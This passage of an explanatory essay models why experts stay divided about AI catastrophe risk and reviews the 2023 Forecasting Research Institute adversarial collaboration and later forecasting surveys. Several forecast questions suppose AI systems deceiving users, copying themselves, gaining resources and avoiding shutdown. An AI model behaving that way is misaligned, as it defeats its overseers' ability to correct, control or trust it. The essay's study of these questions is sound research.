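Another problem is that the distance formula can treat two experts as close even when they disagree about policy. Suppose one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent. They may well disagree about whether to slow AI down, because a 10 percent chance of extinction could justify drastic measures. But their credences are only .09 apart. Even if m were 3, each would give the other's evidence 73 percent of its full effect, and they would ignore each other only if m were above 11.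 Measuring distance in odds might suit this dispute better, since the experts' odds differ by a factor of 11, but O'Connor and Weatherall's results do not show what would happen then.

### Different assumptions about cause and effect

The podcast study best supports a simpler explanation, that experts disagree about catastrophe because they have different pictures of how AI will develop. Two well-known essays from 2022 illustrate this. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. He gave each a probability, multiplied them together and got about 5 percent, an estimate he later raised. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares instead listed things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent.

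Whether people list the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for survival can matter more than the probabilities they assign. Two people could be equally unsure about every condition on their lists and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose each list has six conditions, and each condition has a 61 percent chance of being met. If catastrophe requires all six, its chance is about 5 percent, but if survival requires all six, the chance of catastrophe is about 95 percent.

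Differences in starting credence alone should not last if informative evidence keeps arriving. A skeptic who began with a credence of .01 that the danger is real, and accepted that each new result was three times as likely if it is, would reach .96 after seven independent results. If the disagreement continued after that, it would need another cause, such as distrust or a dispute about what the results mean. If experts differ only in their assumptions, each expert's response to a result should not depend on who reports it.

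### Different values

Different values are a more plausible cause of the split between AI safety and AI ethics. People can agree that an AI system discriminates today and that a later one might escape control, yet disagree about which problem should get the next million dollars. The complaint about distraction is largely a disagreement about priorities, although it also includes the factual claim that attention to one harm reduces attention to the other.

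Values seem less important in the split over catastrophe, where they accounted for only 11.1 percent of the root disagreements that Koçak and colleagues found. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer many of them and may have missed some. But a months-long project that brought opposing forecasters together also found that moral differences were not the main cause of the disagreement.

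A disagreement about values should remain when both sides accept the same facts. Researchers could ask people from each camp how likely various harms are, and then how they would divide a fixed budget among those harms. If the camps gave similar probabilities but divided the budget differently, values would be the better explanation. Distrust would be more likely if their probabilities differed but moved closer together once nobody knew which camp had supplied the evidence.

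### Motivated reasoning

People also tend to believe what suits them, usually without noticing, and this could affect both sides of the AI dispute. Someone who builds AI systems for a living has reason to hope they are safe, and someone who has spent a career warning about them would find it painful to be wrong. Money and rivalry may matter too, although *Measuring the Machine* considers it simplistic to blame them alone for the divide between safety and ethics.

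Expertise does not reliably protect people from bias. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge found that knowledgeable people with strong political views took longer over arguments they disagreed with and spent most of the extra time finding fault with them. Forecasts about AI are especially open to this bias because feedback on them is slow.

Small biases can add up. Suppose someone's hopes tilt the odds by 10 percent at each of five stages: choosing what to read, judging it, remembering it, framing the question and deciding which experts to believe. Together, these tilt the odds by 61 percent. If this happened with each of ten pieces of perfectly balanced evidence, two people who both started at .5 but had opposite hopes would end up at about .99 and .01.

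Motivated reasoning is hard to tell apart from ordinary learning, because people with different starting beliefs can reasonably judge the same source differently. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) separates the two experimentally. Participants gave an estimate that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below, and a source then said the answer was above or below it. This message gave them no reason to think the source more or less truthful, so anyone who trusted it more when the answer was politically welcome was engaging in motivated reasoning. Thaler found evidence of this on subjects including immigration, crime and climate change.

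The same method could work for AI. Experts could estimate how often a system will deceive its users in a planned test, and then judge a source that says the rate is higher or lower than their estimate. If skeptics trusted the source more when it said "lower", and pessimists when it said "higher", neither agreement-weighted trust nor different starting beliefs would explain this difference, provided the experts knew nothing about the source's own views.

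### An experiment that could separate them

A single experiment could test all four explanations. Researchers would recruit experts who doubt that AI is very dangerous and show each of them one result that makes AI look either more or less dangerous. The researchers would attribute the result either to a fellow skeptic or to a well-known pessimist, then ask each expert how likely the danger now seems.

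| Explanation | Alarming result from a fellow skeptic | Alarming result from a pessimist | Reassuring result from a pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement-weighted trust | Nearly full effect | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
| Different causal assumptions | As much effect as their assumptions allow | Same as from a skeptic | Same as from a skeptic |
| Different values | Changes their estimate, but perhaps not their priorities | Same as from a skeptic | Same as from a skeptic |
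| Motivated reasoning | Reduced effect | Reduced effect | Full effect |

The last column is the most useful because distrust and motivated reasoning differ most there. It would also show whether skeptics merely suspect pessimists of bias. If so, they should find good news from a pessimist especially convincing, as in Young and de-Wit's model.

The experiment might find support for more than one explanation. Field's survey already used part of this design, since it assigned texts at random and measured opinions before and after. But its four texts differed in author, argument and tone. Giving everyone the same text and changing only the author's name would show how much the name matters.

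## What would reunite a divided community in the models?

If distrust keeps two camps apart, the trust rule itself shows where a remedy could act. Rearranged, its simple form is:

new credence = old credence + (1 − w) × (credence with full trust − old credence)

Once the discount, w, reaches 1, more evidence from the same source makes no difference, however strong it is. A remedy has to lower m or d, or give the listener evidence that doesn't depend on that source.

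Karl, the skeptic from the earlier example, stopped listening to Ian after one round. With m at 2, Karl's credence was .27 and Ian's was .88. The table shows what Karl's credence would be after one more result of seven successes in ten, assuming B's success rate is either .6 or .4.

| Change | Discount | Karl's new credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | .27 |
| m falls to 1.5 | .92 | .30 |
| m falls to 1 | .61 | .42 |
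| The report comes from someone at .60 | .66 | .40 |
| Karl can check Ian's data fully | 0 | .65 |
| Karl runs the trial himself | 0 | .65 |

### Lowering the mistrust multiplier

A small cut in m may help only briefly. With m at 1.5, Ian's report moves Karl from .27 to .30, but it also moves Ian from .88 to .97. That leaves them .67 apart, so Karl ignores Ian again. With m at 1, Karl never stops listening completely. A second report of seven successes takes him to .58, and he starts testing B himself.

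How far m has to fall depends on how far apart the camps are. A skeptic with credence .27 in B will listen to someone almost certain of B only if m is below about 1.37. If the skeptics anti-update, they end up below .01 while the believers are above .99, so m has to fall almost to 1 before the believers' evidence stops making them more skeptical.

In the model m is a constant, so nothing the agents do can lower it. O'Connor and Weatherall consider whether scientists should drop the trust rule and treat all evidence alike, which would mean setting m to 0. They hesitate because some sources do mislead. A more modest change would be to give Karl a reason to judge Ian's honesty separately from his opinions. For example, if Karl learned that inspectors had found Ian's records accurate, he might stop treating Ian's enthusiasm for B as a sign of bad data.

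### A neutral party

For the Lyme dispute, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral party, such as independent researchers convened through the National Science Foundation, write survey articles and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They hope that entrenched researchers would trust people whose beliefs are closer to their own than the opposing camp's are. They did not simulate this remedy, but in their formula it would work by reducing d, the distance between beliefs.

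Suppose a mediator has a credence of .60 in B, and Jill, who was between Ian and Karl, is no longer there. The mediator runs several trials and gets seven successes in ten each time. Karl's unrounded credence at the start is .272, so the distance is .328 and the discount is .656. Full trust would take him to .654. His new credence is therefore:

.344 × .654 + .656 × .272 = .403

What happens next depends on whether the mediator changes its mind.

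| Report | Karl, if the mediator stays at .60 | Credence of a mediator that learns, before each trial | Karl, if the mediator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | .40 | .60 | .40 |
| Second | .63 | .88 | .42 |
| Third | .88 | .97 | .42 |

The fixed mediator succeeds because each report brings Karl's credence closer to the mediator's, so he trusts the next report more. After the second report, his credence is above .5 and he will try B himself. The mediator that learns has reached a credence of .88 by its second trial, and Karl discards 96 percent of that report's effect. By the third trial its credence is .97, and he ignores it as he ignored Ian.

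The mediator that loses Karl's trust has reasoned correctly, since someone who starts with a credence of .60 and sees 14 successes in 20 trials should end up at .97. A mediator that stays at .60 is either failing to learn or withholding its conclusion, and only the second is acceptable in a scientific review. A panel could publish its data without a verdict, but readers would then lose the opinion of the people who had studied the evidence most closely.

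The example also assumes that Karl judges the mediator by what it believed before each trial. If he judged it by a conclusion published alongside the results, he would compare himself with a mediator at .88 and ignore even the first report.

A panel could also wait and publish its results in one report. If the mediator that learns combined its first two trials, while Karl still took it to be at .60, he would rise to .49 instead of .42. Combining three trials would take him to .51, just enough for him to start testing B. This favors one large review over a series of small ones when the reviewers are likely to become convinced along the way. The panel could also replace its reviewers. After the first mediator had lost Karl's trust at .42, a new mediator at .60 reporting the same result would raise him to .65.

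Still, a single report from a mediator at .60 would take Karl only to .52, even if it proved conclusively that B is better. A mediator at .50 would be more persuasive, and if the mediator stayed at .50, two reports of seven successes would take Karl to .81. Agents below .5 would be no use as mediators, because in the model they don't test B and so have nothing to report.

A review panel avoids that last problem by collecting other people's trials. The model doesn't cover this case, because O'Connor and Weatherall's agents report only their own results. But if Karl learns that the panel's evidence came from Ian, he may still judge it by his distance from Ian. The panel then helps only if Karl believes it has checked Ian's work.

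Some communities already contain mediators. In the original example, two good reports from Ian brought Jill to just over .50, so she began to test B. Karl ignores Ian but not Jill, whose belief is only .23 away from his. If she also got seven successes in ten, her report would lift Karl to .48, and a second one would take him to about .57. People who change their minds slowly may therefore be valuable to a divided community, provided their beliefs stay close to the skeptics' long enough to influence them.

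### Bridges and wider exposure

Other modelers have simulated similar remedies, mostly in models where agents influence one another's opinions directly and don't gather evidence. *Bounded confidence dynamics generates opinion cascades on growing scale-free networks*, a 2025 paper, adds new agents to a network that has already split into a large and a small cluster. A newcomer linked to both attracts opinions from each side and brings the clusters closer together. In the paper's analysis, the clusters are only slightly too far apart to influence each other, which is where one agent in the middle should help most.

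A neutral group can have the same effect, but only if people see what it shares. In *From Content Sharing to Opinion Shaping* (2026), a neutral group pulls two opposed communities toward moderation in a classical model where people average their neighbors' opinions. When people instead share content selectively, less content passes between the two communities, and their opinions stay apart.

It may also matter who the moderating people are. *Modified Axelrod Model Showing Opinion Convergence And Polarization In Realistic Scale-Free Networks* (2025) tests making some agents "empathetic" after opinions have formed. This did little when the agents were chosen at random, but it made the population much less polarized when they were chosen from the best-connected agents. The strategy required changing about 60 percent of the agents with above-average connections. The paper compares these agents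 to social media influencers and describes the strategy as very hard to carry out.

Other studies change which opinions agents are exposed to. In *Towards Consensus* (2022), a planner can substantially reduce polarization by linking people who disagree, often with only a few changes to the network. *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge* (2021) gives each agent random input from the whole network, which prevents echo chambers from forming and breaks up existing ones.

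*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests both kinds of exposure on simulated people run by language models. Showing them mostly opposing views greatly reduced polarization compared with showing them similar views, and a random selection had a weaker effect. But neither lowered the correlation between neighbors' beliefs, which was .38 with similar views, .41 with opposing views and .45 with random ones. Local clusters of agreement therefore survived even as the population became less extreme.

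These results don't carry over to a community that distrust has divided. In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, everyone already sees everyone's results, so there are no links to add. Comparing distrust with conformity, they argue that more links should help a community that has split into conforming cliques, because information can flow more freely between them. But they argue that new contacts will make no difference when distrust caused the split, unless people have some reason to trust them.

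More varied exposure can even deepen a split. In the model in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), this happens when people mostly move away from the views they meet, whereas exposure heals the split when they move toward them. The paper cites a field experiment in which a month of opposing views, supplied by a bot, made Republican participants substantially more conservative. The change among Democrats was not statistically significant. It also cites an experiment in which exposure to opposing views reduced hostility between the parties, and large trials on social media platforms that found little effect on attitudes. Since most people do not move away from the views they meet, the usual risk may be that exposure has no effect.

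What people share can matter as much as whom they hear from. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates a dispute between two theories of combustion. The older theory says that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and the newer says that it takes up oxygen. Eight agents observe how much gas the burning material absorbs, and eight observe how its mass changes. Only the change in mass distinguishes the theories, because both predict the same gas uptake.

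Each agent keeps a set of predictions for each theory and a separate number for how strongly it favors that theory. When the groups shared only their predictions, those who observed gas came to favor phlogiston and those who observed mass came to favor oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favored each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. The gas observers needed to know both what the oxygen theory predicted and how well it had fit evidence they hadn't seen.

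This is an argument against a mediator that hides its verdict. But in Hallgren and colleagues' model, the two groups see different evidence and agents don't trust people less for disagreeing, so a colleague's verdict is useful to them, whereas Karl treats it as a reason to stop listening. A panel may therefore do better to announce its conclusion when the camps have seen different evidence, and to withhold it when they have seen the same evidence and distrust each other.

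### Evidence Karl can check

Karl does not need to trust Ian if he can verify the evidence himself. If he inspects the patients' records and confirms that seven of ten recovered, the report has its full effect and he moves from .27 to .65 at once, even though he still thinks Ian is too optimistic about B.

Even an imperfect check can lead Karl to test B. Before hearing from Ian, Karl puts the probability of exactly seven successes at about .09. If inspecting the records makes him 63 percent sure that the result is genuine, his credence reaches .50 and he starts testing B. If he is 80 percent sure, it reaches .57.

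Checking individual results does not protect Karl from someone who chooses which results to show him. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a 1957 pamphlet from the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, an industry body that posed as a source of health research. The pamphlet, which went to hundreds of thousands of doctors and dentists, emphasized independent studies that had found no link between smoking and cancer and played down those that had found one. A doctor who checked the emphasized studies could have found that they were all genuine.

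They and Justin Bruner also modeled this practice, which they call selective sharing. A propagandist passes on only those real results that happen to favor the worse option, and members of the public, who can't run tests, update their beliefs on what they receive. In many settings of the model, the public ends up with the false belief even though the scientists learn the truth. Selective sharing is easier when studies are small. If B succeeds 60 percent of the time, about 17 percent of ten-patient trials will have more failures than successes, but fewer than 2 percent of hundred-patient trials will. To be safe, Karl needs to see all the trials as well as check the ones he sees.

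If Karl ran the trial himself, neither worry would apply, because agents always trust their own results. But a small trial could easily leave him more confident in his mistaken view. If B's true success rate is .6, the chance that his own results will bring him above .5 is 38 percent with ten patients, 71 percent with thirty and 96 percent with a hundred.

But Karl doesn't want to run the test. At .27, he expects B to cure about 4.5 patients in ten and A to cure five. A doctor may reasonably refuse to give patients a treatment that looks worse to him. Skeptics may be reluctant even where the ethics are easier because exploration is, as Zollman notes, a kind of public good. A person who tries an option that looks inferior can expect a worse result, while the whole group benefits from what that person learns. So someone else may have to pay skeptics to run the test.

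### Two other trust rules

Under Weatherall and O'Connor's alternative rule for several questions, people judge each other by the question on which their beliefs are closest. If Karl and Ian were only .10 apart on some other question, Karl would discount Ian's next report about B by 20 percent. If Ian then reported seven successes in ten, Karl's belief about B would rise from .27 to .58.

Two people with random credences have a 75 percent chance of being less than .5 apart on one question. Their chance of being this close on at least one question rises to 94 percent with two questions and 98 percent with three. When m is 2, any pair this close on at least one question would listen to each other. Someone who agreed with one camp about vaccines and with the other about genetically modified crops could also learn from both.

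But the rule does not help two camps that disagree about everything, and moderate distrust tends to produce such camps. It can also make people too trusting. Almost everyone agrees about something, such as whether the earth goes around the sun, and if that counted, every source would earn nearly full trust. Uncle Matt, who has documents about murdered journalists, would be as credible as a good doctor. To prevent this, people would have to agree on which questions are relevant, and even then a dishonest source could claim to share the listener's view on one of them.

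The other rule, which O'Connor and Weatherall suggest as a defense against misleading sources, is to distrust only sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's. This may protect scientists without dividing them. If several doctors test B and typically see six successes in ten, Ian's seven are unremarkable, and Karl has no reason to discount them. But a company that reported seven successes in ten every time, when the true rate was .4, would soon stand out. An honest trial would produce at least seven successes about once in 18 attempts, and three in a row would all do so about once in 6,000.

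This rule needs many independent sources. If Ian is the only doctor testing B, Karl has nobody to compare him with. The rule also assumes that most sources are sound, and the heart drug example in O'Connor and Weatherall's survey of false beliefs in science shows how badly that assumption can fail.

In the late 1970s, researchers began to study whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, who had first proposed the idea, wanted trials to count deaths from heart attacks. Drug companies funded other researchers, who measured only whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular. The drugs did this, and doctors prescribed them widely. In the late 1980s, a large trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate, more than 100,000 people may have died because of them.

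Holman and Bruner modeled how such funding can fill a field with results that favor the worse option, without anyone faking results. This happens because scientists with more money produce more studies and place more of their students in jobs. A scientist who distrusted statistical outliers in that field would have distrusted the researchers with the better method.

### What restored trust can cost

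Each remedy also makes it easier to deceive the community. For example, when B is the worse treatment and m is 2, a doctor at .30 ignores the company promoting B as long as it claims to be certain. If it claims to be undecided, at .50, she gives its report 60 percent of its full effect. One invented result of seven successes in ten then moves her to .53, and she starts giving her patients B.

The tobacco committee did something similar. A prominent geneticist led it, so from outside it would have looked much like the neutral body that O'Connor and Weatherall propose for Lyme disease. A skeptic therefore needs to know more than a mediator's stated opinion, for example who funds its work and whether it publishes results that its funders dislike.

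Limiting how much attention any one source gets may offer some protection. *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026) places one manipulative agent among ordinary ones. When the ordinary agents chose their topics of conversation at random, they resisted the manipulator far better in every kind of network tested. An agent that did this benefited immediately, even if few others did.

Restoring trust too soon can do harm, even among honest people. A community needs what Zollman calls transient diversity, a period in which its members hold different views and so keep testing different options. In his review of the field, he reports that diversity helps with hard problems in both models and experiments. It does little for easy problems, because people can usually solve those on their own.

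The usual historical example is the early consensus that bacteria don't cause stomach ulcers. *Rethinking the History of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) re-examines that history and its relevance to these models, so the example may be weaker evidence than it looks. The danger is still easy to see in the arithmetic.

Suppose three doctors are testing B, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. Rosa's credence that B is better is .80, and her two colleagues are at .55. By bad luck, each colleague sees only four successes in ten, while Rosa sees five. If everyone trusts everyone, Rosa falls to .44, and all three give up B and never find out that it was better. If m is 2, she discounts her colleagues' results by half, ends at .63 and keeps testing B.

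Her colleagues have dropped to .19, but they are still just close enough to her to give her next report a little weight. If she then sees seven successes in ten, she rises to .89 but they rise only to .24, and from then on they ignore her. The distrust that earlier kept the better treatment in use now stops it from spreading, so her colleagues need a mediator.

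## What has been tried between the AI risk camps, and what happened?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and paid them to work out why. After eight weeks they still disagreed. The institute recorded everyone's credences, so we can roughly test whether agreement-weighted trust was sustaining the disagreement between the two sides.

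### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It followed a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other, and critics suspected that the participants had not spent long enough on the arguments.

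The new study had 11 skeptics and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

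The skeptics read material on AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

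| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the skeptics' mean moved away from the concerned group's. The skeptics had little influence on the concerned group's shift. Six of the group's members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

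Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because in a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them. This also counts against the limited-memory model, in which people split because they forget opposing reasons. Most participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but three concerned participants and one skeptic were not.

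A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The sample is very small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how large the gap is among AI researchers in general.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 resulting questions and about an hour on each of four more, one of which ran until 2070.

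For each question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was. A good crux is a question that could realistically go either way and whose answer would greatly change the estimated likelihood of catastrophe. Skeptics would be alarmed if AI caused two mass disasters by 2030, but they thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn little from waiting to find out.

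The table shows the median answers to six of the questions. For comparison, the groups initially put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and 0.1 percent.

| What might happen by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Catastrophe if it does: concerned | Catastrophe if it does: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
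| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

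The first question did most to bring opponents together. It asks whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find all three abilities by the end of 2030. For the median pair of opponents, the estimates of catastrophe began 22.7 percentage points apart. If the answer is yes, their gap would grow to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic only slightly more. If the answer is no, the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining their two forecasts gives about a 22 percent chance of yes, so the gap they should expect is:

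.22 × 30.3 + .78 × 19.2 = 21.6

The best crux would therefore narrow the gap by only about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at about 5 percent, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Most of the reduction would come from the concerned side becoming less worried if the abilities failed to appear.

People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. After ten minutes on the question about two mass disasters, the concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37 percent for catastrophe if the disasters happened. After about an hour on a more detailed version, their median was 17 percent. They had also not expected new AI policies to affect their estimates much, but several of them later said growing political attention had made them less worried.

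The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at most economically useful mental work by 2100. The concerned group saw a 40 percent chance, and the skeptics a 30 percent chance, of a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe drop in well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

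### Does distrust explain the gap?

In the simplest version of the model, the two groups would have ignored each other's evidence only if m was at least 4, because their median credences started at .25 and .001, a distance of .249. O'Connor and Weatherall ran their simulations with m between 0 and 3. Even at 3, each side would have given the other's evidence a quarter of its full effect.

Only the participants with the most extreme estimates could have ignored each other. The highest estimate in the concerned group was 65 percent and the lowest among the skeptics was almost 0, so those two would have ignored each other if m was above about 1.54. But the lowest estimate in the concerned group was 4 percent and the highest among the skeptics was 3 percent, so the community had people in the middle who could serve as the mediators that Karl lacked.

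Counting more beliefs is one way to rescue the model. The table adds three questions on which the groups' medians were far apart and uses the straight-line distance from Weatherall and O'Connor's work on factions.

| Beliefs included | Distance | m needed for silence |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | .25 | 4.0 |
| Also: world output grows 15% in a single year by 2070 | .48 | 2.1 |
| Also: four peer-reviewed cases of AI pursuing goals such as self-preservation by 2030 | .70 | 1.4 |
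| Also: the US requires testing before AI systems are released by 2030 | .99 | 1.0 |

With four beliefs, ordinary mistrust would be enough to make both sides stop listening to each other. But adding a question can never reduce the distance, so a modeler who keeps adding questions can make almost any two groups stop listening. There is no obvious reason to include the last question, about required testing, since the median person on each side said that such testing would not change their estimate of catastrophe at all. If the participants had judged one another by the belief they shared most closely, they could have used the chance of a theoretical solution to alignment, where the distance would have been 0 because both medians were 5 percent.

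Distance can also be measured in odds. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe began about 333 times as high as the skeptics' and ended about 208 times as high, which looks more like a deep disagreement than .249 does. But the lowest skeptic gave a chance of one in a billion, with odds a million times lower than the median skeptic's. That gap is much larger than the one between the two groups, so an odds version of the trust rule would predict the worst distrust inside the skeptical camp, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues describe distrust between the camps.

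For each group, the most informative question to be answered by 2030 was whether experts on its own side would change their minds. If the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25 to 6 percent, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change theirs at all. One skeptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group would learn more from superforecasters than the skeptics would from alignment researchers, so the distrust was unequal, whereas O'Connor and Weatherall's formula always makes it equal.

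However, the skeptics distrusted other people's judgment, whereas Karl distrusts Ian's data. The skeptics were willing to consider test results. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold from 0.1 percent if METR or a similar group found the three dangerous abilities, even though METR exists because people worry about such abilities. Someone who ignored the other camp's evidence would not change their estimate.

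The participants also had little new evidence to discount. In the model, agents change their credences when somebody reports a trial, but the participants spent eight weeks mostly exchanging arguments, many of which they had probably met before. Without trial results, even agents who trusted one another completely would have kept their different credences. Rosenberg and colleagues think the disagreement reflects broader differences in outlook. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly and put little weight on long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as superhuman AI.

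That explanation fits the figures better than agreement-weighted trust does. It also fits the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, in which the most common disagreements were about cause and effect. But distrust may still have mattered, because people have little reason to be moved by the theoretical arguments of someone whose judgment they doubt.

### How the questions are turning out

A yes to some of the questions would change each group's estimate of catastrophe only a little. The mathematical question in the table asks whether AI will be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on Hilbert's list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The skeptics gave this a 20 percent chance and the concerned group gave it 10 percent. The median skeptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The concerned group would be slightly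 less worried if it happened, putting the risk at 20 percent rather than about 24 percent.

The question about forecasting is closer to settled than it was in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the best AI was approaching the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, but was still far behind the site's professional forecasters. The essay's title suggests that newer systems have caught up. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) also reports that the professionals are ahead of individual AI systems, and warns that studies claiming otherwise often test AI on past events whose outcomes may have leaked into the AI's sources. The METR question stays open until the end of 2030 unless an evaluator reports all three abilities before then.

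In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated AI's near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to results that occurred.

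If trust is based on past success, this record should make the superforecasters somewhat less credible on the pace of AI. It is weaker evidence about their extinction forecasts, because someone who expected AI to take longer to win a gold medal in mathematics could still be right that such an AI won't kill anyone.

### Forecasters converge on the pace of AI

The institute has continued to survey both kinds of forecaster. It worked with METR on its pilot survey, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), which asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI sped up AI research. It also surveys a much larger panel repeatedly over three years.

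The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two averages fell from 0.36 to 0.17.

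On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do.

| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% | 80% |
| When this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| When AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |

To meet the demanding definition of general intelligence, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The question also requires panelists to predict what other panelists will think, so their answers are easy to misreport as direct forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report on the panel after criticism of an error involving that kind of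 question, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

This looks like the convergence that eight weeks of discussion failed to produce, and the most likely cause is AI's visible progress. During the survey itself, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do software tasks of about three hours with 80 percent success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. However, the panel's experts include economists and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, so they are not equivalent to the concerned camp. The questions are also about how capable and important AI will be, on which the two camps in the 2023 study already agreed more than they did about catastrophe.

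### Common ground between two famous forecasts

Another attempt involved people who had argued in public. In April 2025, one group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did.

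That July, authors from both sides attended a two-day workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the others rewrote until they all accepted it. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in November 2025 and lists 11 points of agreement.

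Both sides say that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to improve its own AI very quickly. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check those measures, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection.

Both sides also accept that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply, and that the world will not be normal at all if strong AGI arrives within a decade. They disagree about whether it will arrive that soon. At the time, the *AI 2027* authors' median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon.

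The statement shows that people with very different expectations can agree on what to do, which matters to a government that has to act before it knows who is right. In the models, it might also help if people trust one another according to the belief they share most closely. But it did not record anyone's credence before and after, and the central disagreement remained. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* team, calls that disagreement "paradigmatic" because the team expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years. Narayanan and Kapoor explain, in a guide in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground is hard to find.

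The *AI 2027* team has changed its forecasts, but it attributes the changes to events and better modeling rather than to its opponents. By the time of the statement, its members' median dates were two to four years later than when the scenario was published. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows two members moving back toward earlier dates in 2026, and the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortens its estimates slightly again.

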